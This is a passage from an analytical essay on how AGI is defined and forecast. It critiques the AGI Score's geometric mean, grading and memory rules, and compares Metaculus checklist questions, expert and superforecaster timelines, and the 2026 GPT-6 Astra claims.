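GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make a true geometric mean zero, because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. Fourati reports 16 percent because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the result would be 8 percent. For most negative exponents, GPT-5's overall score is close to zero regardless of its scores in the other nine domains.

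A change in one domain can therefore change the measure sharply. Fourati simulated a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 percent on memory storage instead of 0. Its AGI Score would rise by three points, but its coherence score would rise from 24 to about 55. The system with amnesia and perfect marks elsewhere would score under 40 percent on his measure, compared with an AGI Score of 90 percent. The lower figure may well better describe how useful such a system is, but a small disagreement between judges over whether a domain deserves 0 or 30 percent would also change the result greatly.

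As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these scores are closer to his 24 percent for the model than to 58 percent. This is weak evidence because his measure and ARC-AGI-2 measure different things. Harder or easier puzzles would have changed the ARC-AGI-2 scores without affecting the 24 percent.

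### Human tests and machine test-takers

The loadings in a factor analysis describe the people who took the tests. Because human abilities are correlated in known ways, researchers can infer a lot about a person from a short test, but they may learn much less about a machine from the same result.

One of the retrieval tests uses the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the ink color of a word if the word spells a different color. To pass, a system must show a delay of less than 90 milliseconds. A program that identified colors from pixels and couldn't read would show no delay, but that wouldn't mean it was good at recalling names. The general question is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes this as a question of construct validity and reports that AI evaluation has given it little attention.

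*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) helps to separate the uses of a score based on CHC theory. Using the score only to describe how a system did on certain tasks mostly requires careful sampling and marking. Using it to measure an underlying ability or predict performance elsewhere requires more evidence. Comparing different families of models also requires evidence that the test items mean the same thing for each family.

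Hendrycks and colleagues accept some of this. They treat the visual puzzles as a test of abstract reasoning, not as a strong proxy for overall intelligence. To catch memorized answers, they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or write similar new ones, and they usually treat a good result on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient. These precautions make the score describe performance more accurately, but they do not show that the ten domains are the right way to divide up a machine's abilities.

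A forecast about the score can still be checked, because two judges can agree that a system scored 95 percent while disagreeing about whether the test measures intelligence. The validity problem affects what people may conclude from the score, such as which jobs the system could do.

### Does a notebook count as memory?

Practitioners often work around a model's poor memory by giving it a very long context window (the text it can take in at once) or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and try to exclude them. They require tests of memory storage to take place in a new session, with external tools off.

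One could object that people also use notebooks and that, as in the Levels of AGI framework, how a system remembers shouldn't matter to a definition based on capability. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention and fail when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. They argue that search retrieves facts from a database but can't replace an integrated memory that learns from experience.

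If the paper is right about long contexts, a sufficiently long test would reveal the weakness even without a ban on external tools. The ban matters most when a workaround succeeds. Suppose a system writes notes during each session, reads them at the start of the next, and passes every memory test. One judge might call the notes an external tool and award 0 points, while another might call them part of the system and award 10. If the system has 87 points from the other domains, its total would be 87 or 97.

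The paper does not settle this case. It suggests that a memory system *might* continually adjust the model's weights, but doesn't require it to. Its rules on tools also vary, since the questions on current affairs allow search. It is also unclear how much text or video counts as "48 hours' worth of experiences" for a system that can read a novel in seconds.

### Who does the grading

The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed dataset, and people grade the results by hand. Evaluators can therefore switch to better tests as old ones leak into training data, but they may also disagree about the score. Two points depend on whether a synthetic voice sounds natural. Another four come from visual puzzles that the group keeps private, so an outside grader would have to find substitutes.

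Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish different estimates and readers to decide whether each grader was reasonable. That may be enough for a public discussion, but a forecasting question needs a single answer. Agreement between graders is usually checked by measuring inter-rater reliability, which *Measurement Without Validity* describes as the consistency of the scoring process. Several people could grade the same system separately and publish how often they agree. A cut-off of 95 would be much more credible if their totals usually differed by no more than two points than if they differed by ten.

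### Forecasts in AGI Scores

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. The forecast probably held, but in August 2026 the project website had no newer scores to check it against.

Khoja, one of the 33 authors, has made a more precise forecast. He gives a 50 percent chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. With Hiscott, he bases this on a review of the domains where GPT-5 lost points. They expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps:

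- **Visual reasoning:** on part of a test called SPACE, scores rose from 43.8 percent for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 70.8 percent for GPT-5. The pass mark is 80.
- **Spatial memory:** on a test called MindCube, scores rose from 38.8 to 59.7 percent between the same two models. The pass mark, on a version of that test, is 90.
- **Intuitive physics:** the best models did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a video was physically plausible. The pass mark is 85 percent.

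Long-term memory storage was the exception. Khoja and Hiscott thought it needed a breakthrough, though perhaps only one as big as the first reasoning models in 2024.

In a later note on the republished Khoja and Hiscott essay, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident. The threshold is 95 *or more* in the note but *above* 95 in the essay. Points in the framework are whole numbers, so a system could score exactly 95 and meet only the note's threshold.

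The cut-off also determines which weaknesses are acceptable. A system with no long-term memory storage can't score above 90, so either version requires at least some progress there. But a system that invents facts as often as GPT-5 did loses only four points for it, so it could still score 96.

To turn Khoja's forecast into a question that others can judge, someone has to name the graders and fix the cut-off, the version of the task list and the permitted tools. The question could be: "Will a company publicly release a system by December 31, 2028, that at least two of three named graders score at 95 or more by June 30, 2029?" The fine print would specify whether saved notes count as memory and where the system may use search. It should also require the same settings on every test, because extra thinking time can help with the reasoning tests but counts against the system on the speed tests.

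## Forecasters' checklists, and whether every definition is arbitrary or soon outdated

Forecasters were writing questions with fixed criteria years before anyone proposed an AGI Score. Two long-running examples are on Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. Anthony (2020) asked in January when the public would learn of the first "weakly general" AI (*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*), and a harder question about "general AI" followed in August. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early wording of the weak question. Manifold, a prediction-market site, copies the criteria of the harder one in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

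| Area | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Consistently pass a Turing test at the standard set for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer dataset by Hendrycks and others |
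| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt each |
| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

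In a Turing test, judges talk to a machine and try to tell it from a person. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The vase broke the shelf because it was too heavy," "it" must refer to the vase.

Both checklists specify tasks, pass marks, accepted evidence and a judge, which are most of what OpenAI's charter definition leaves out. For the weak question, either a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. For the general question, such a panel can also settle the matter without a demonstration.

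Exact pass marks can still lead to odd rulings. Suppose the answer key for one subject in the general question's dataset is wrong on 30 percent of the items. A system that answers everything correctly would score 70 percent in that subject and fail, while one that had memorized the faulty key would pass. The SAT condition is hard to check because developers train their models on much of the public web and rarely publish a full list of the training data, so outsiders can't count the SAT exams in it.

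Both questions also require a "single unified software system", integrated enough to explain its answer to a test problem or describe what it is doing in the game. This requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of specialized programs, but judges could disagree about what counts as a bundle. If a chatbot hands the game to a separate game-playing program and reports on its progress, one judge could accept it because it can explain what is happening, and another could reject it as a bundle. A company could also train one model on exactly the four required tasks. That model would be unified by any technical standard, yet it might be useless at a fifth task.

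A system could therefore meet the criteria without being what most people mean by AGI. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance of this at 76 percent for the general question. The market had only seven traders, and its creator's opinion will decide the outcome.

### A date that stayed two years away

The median of the community prediction is the date by which forecasters collectively see a 50% chance that a system will have met the criteria. Copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) show how the two medians moved. The 2022 figures come from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

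| Reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hadshar, October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | December 11, 2026 | – |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | – | April 4, 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | – |
| Anthony, October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |

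In January 2025, the median forecast date for weak AGI was about 23 months away. In June 2026, after 17 months of rapid progress in AI, it was about 24 months away and had returned to 2028, the year forecasters had given in 2022. In the most recent forecast, made while the question was still open, the median had moved earlier to September 2027, with a 25 percent chance by September 23, 2026, and a 75 percent chance by November 2029.

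A popular explanation is that AI had met three of the criteria and only the game was delaying the result. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton business school, said in February 2026 that an old Atari game was the only item left, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. A blogger had already written in *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* that the question "seems resolved in spirit since 2020". The game is hard for AI because it requires long exploration and planning and gives few rewards along the way. Companies probably also have little reason to work on a 1984 game when customers pay for coding and office work.

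This explains fairly well why the question stayed open, but it overstates progress on the other three items. A high SAT score doesn't meet the condition on training data, and one system has to pass all four tests. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet no because of both the game and the "unified system" clause.

The game is a weaker explanation of why the date kept moving later. The general question doesn't include it, yet its median moved more than three years later between February and October 2025, while the weak question's median moved about ten months later between January and October. Forecasters may have become more cautious about AI in general, or about the robot that has to build the model car. Both medians moved earlier during 2026, the general one by more.

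### Two targets, twenty years apart

Newer questions replace the checklist with a comparison against professionals or experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, covers AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments.

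The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", uses a target that looks harder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" as one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November 2026 the group's forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The superforecasters' median probability that their milestone would arrive this century was 80 percent. Half of that is 40 percent, so they gave it roughly a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2047. The least confident AI Futures forecaster gave a similar probability for the period before 2028.

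Wording could account for some of the gap. "Every" occupation is stricter than "virtually all" tasks, because a single profession that is hard to automate could delay the milestone for years. The scope of "cognitive" is also unclear. A reader commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked whether it covered visual and spatial tasks, and did not expect AI to match expert mechanical engineers or architects soon.

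But the comparison group has the opposite effect, since top experts are harder to beat than professionals at the 90th percentile. The two groups also disagreed about narrower, more concrete milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. In the spring of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected an "Automated Coder" by mid-2028, meaning an AI so good that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is far harder than completing eight-hour tasks. People who expect it by 2028 disagree with the panel about the speed of progress, however they define AGI.

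Timing may explain some of the gap, because the panel answered in April and May and the AI Futures forecasters published their forecasts in November. The project's forecasts can change quickly while its definition stays the same. In its first update of 2026, the medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

Wording had a clearer effect in older surveys. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the date for even odds was 2047 for AI that could do all tasks better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the automation of all occupations. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap of about 70 years to "definitional choice alone". That is probably too simple, because occupations consist of tasks, so an AI that could do every task should be able to do every job. *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that respondents may not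 have thought carefully about the question, or may have expected customers to prefer people in some jobs. Both forecasts are now outdated, but the gap between them is a reason not to compare forecasts that use different definitions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced a similar result. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date was 2060 for a four-part checklist that combined Montezuma's Revenge with three items from Metaculus's general question. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13 percent chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labor or bring about an equally profound change. The median forecast for transformative AI, defined in the survey as a year in which world output exceeded its previous peak by more than 15 percent, was 3.8 percent.

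These answers aren't perfectly comparable, because 78 superforecasters answered the survey, which offered no reward for accuracy, and at most 34 answered the checklist question. But the difference is large, and many superforecasters apparently expected AI to pass the checklist long before it could replace human labor.

### September 2026: announcements without criteria

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and OpenAI partner, then wrote that "AGI has arrived".

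Neither of them named a definition, test or threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman's remark as a historical claim, like saying that an early smartphone began the smartphone era. On that reading, only later historians could judge it. The remarks wouldn't settle either Metaculus question, because a developer's statement counts only if it says that a system meets the listed criteria.

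Brockman also pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent when the harness, the software around the model, carried forward only notes the model chose to keep. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

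Anyone judging a forecast that a model would score above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 would have needed to know which harness counted. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" under either harness.

The result also makes Montezuma's Revenge seem more achievable. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the ARC-AGI-3 levels. But those games are turn-based, and the Atari game requires good timing, so a judge would still want to see a demonstration.

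The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests and concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Its evidence was uneven, because it relied on results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and nobody had tried some of the other tests on Astra. The available scores vary widely between benchmarks. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

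The comparison also raised again the question of what counts as one system. An internal model more capable than Astra produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Astra only helped formalize and check it. Someone who credits "OpenAI's AI" with the proof is combining the abilities of two systems, which Metaculus's unified clause forbids.

One of the listed tests is a set of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus cited the tasks in his response to Huang. The two bettors agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, mastering a new video game within hours and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others are to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an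 Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, and a system must succeed at one or more of these three to reach eight. Judges could use software to check the proofs, but they might argue for years about whether a screenplay is Oscar-caliber.

Two Australian researchers told Information Age that they doubted the announcements. Toby Walsh said he would "eat my hat" if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Someone could test this, though the test would need a limit on how obscure the failures could be. Rebecca Johnson said Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

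### Is any line worth drawing?

A common objection to all these definitions is that a forecast about crossing any such line means little, because AI improves gradually, in many abilities at once, and nothing special happens when a machine reaches the human level. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, calls that level "an arbitrary point". People could draw the line elsewhere, and some do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when models mastered language. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from far less data than today's models need.

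The premises seem right, but forecasts can still be scored against an arbitrary definition. A voting age of 18 is arbitrary, yet officials rarely disagree about who has reached it. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewing their own predictions found that AI had "decisively achieved" one about solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, because several systems earned perfect scores. Another prediction required a text adventure game that the forecaster considered as good as a named favorite, so only that forecaster can settle it with any authority.

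Tests can also go out of date. A checkable criterion has to be specific, and developers can train for a specific test once they know it. Even if they don't, better models eventually reach the top of the scale, and their scores no longer show which is better. ARC Prize is on its third generation of tests for this reason and says its benchmarks "must advance" as AI does. GPT-5 had scored below 20 percent on the second generation, but in the second half of 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected the highest score before 2027 to be about 96.5 percent.

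This makes a score less informative about intelligence, but an old question can still be resolved. A judge in 2030 could still check whether a system explored all 24 rooms. The greater danger is that people will keep quoting the forecast under its title, "weakly general AI", when it has largely become a forecast about a video game and some training data. Replacing the tasks, as in DeepMind's living benchmark, would change the question.

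A deeper objection is that AGI marks no milestone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI will not have sudden effects on reaching any level of capability, because the effects depend on how businesses and governments adopt the technology, which takes much longer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), argued that the term creates an illusion of agreement and hides value judgments about which abilities matter. According to an argument on the blog Astral Codex Ten, people would learn more by working out what AGI will look like than by estimating its date, just as people in earlier centuries would have gained more from predicting which industries the industrial revolution would change first.

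Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on an empirical claim that could be false. If AI that matches the best researchers greatly speeds up AI research, as the AI Futures Project expects, that capability would matter much more than the others, even before most businesses had adopted it. If progress also depends on slow experiments, scarce chips and cautious customers, AI may reach that point without much sudden change. In either case, a forecaster would learn more from a question about AI research than from one about AGI in general.

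The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the vaguer term in June 2026 by comparing AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area, which is clear from afar and vague close up. A driver leaving New York knows which way to go, and the lack of an agreed boundary matters only near the end of the trip, when passengers may disagree about whether a town is in the Bay Area.

The comparison suggests that forecasters need a less precise definition of AGI when their predictions are further apart. If one person expects AGI in 2027 and another in 2047, they can have a useful argument without settling whether a system has to remember last week's conversation or assemble a model car. If AI beats top experts at nearly everything by 2029, the second person's forecast will have been far too late under almost any definition. But a bet on whether AGI will exist by December 31, 2027, could depend entirely on whether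 the definition includes such requirements.
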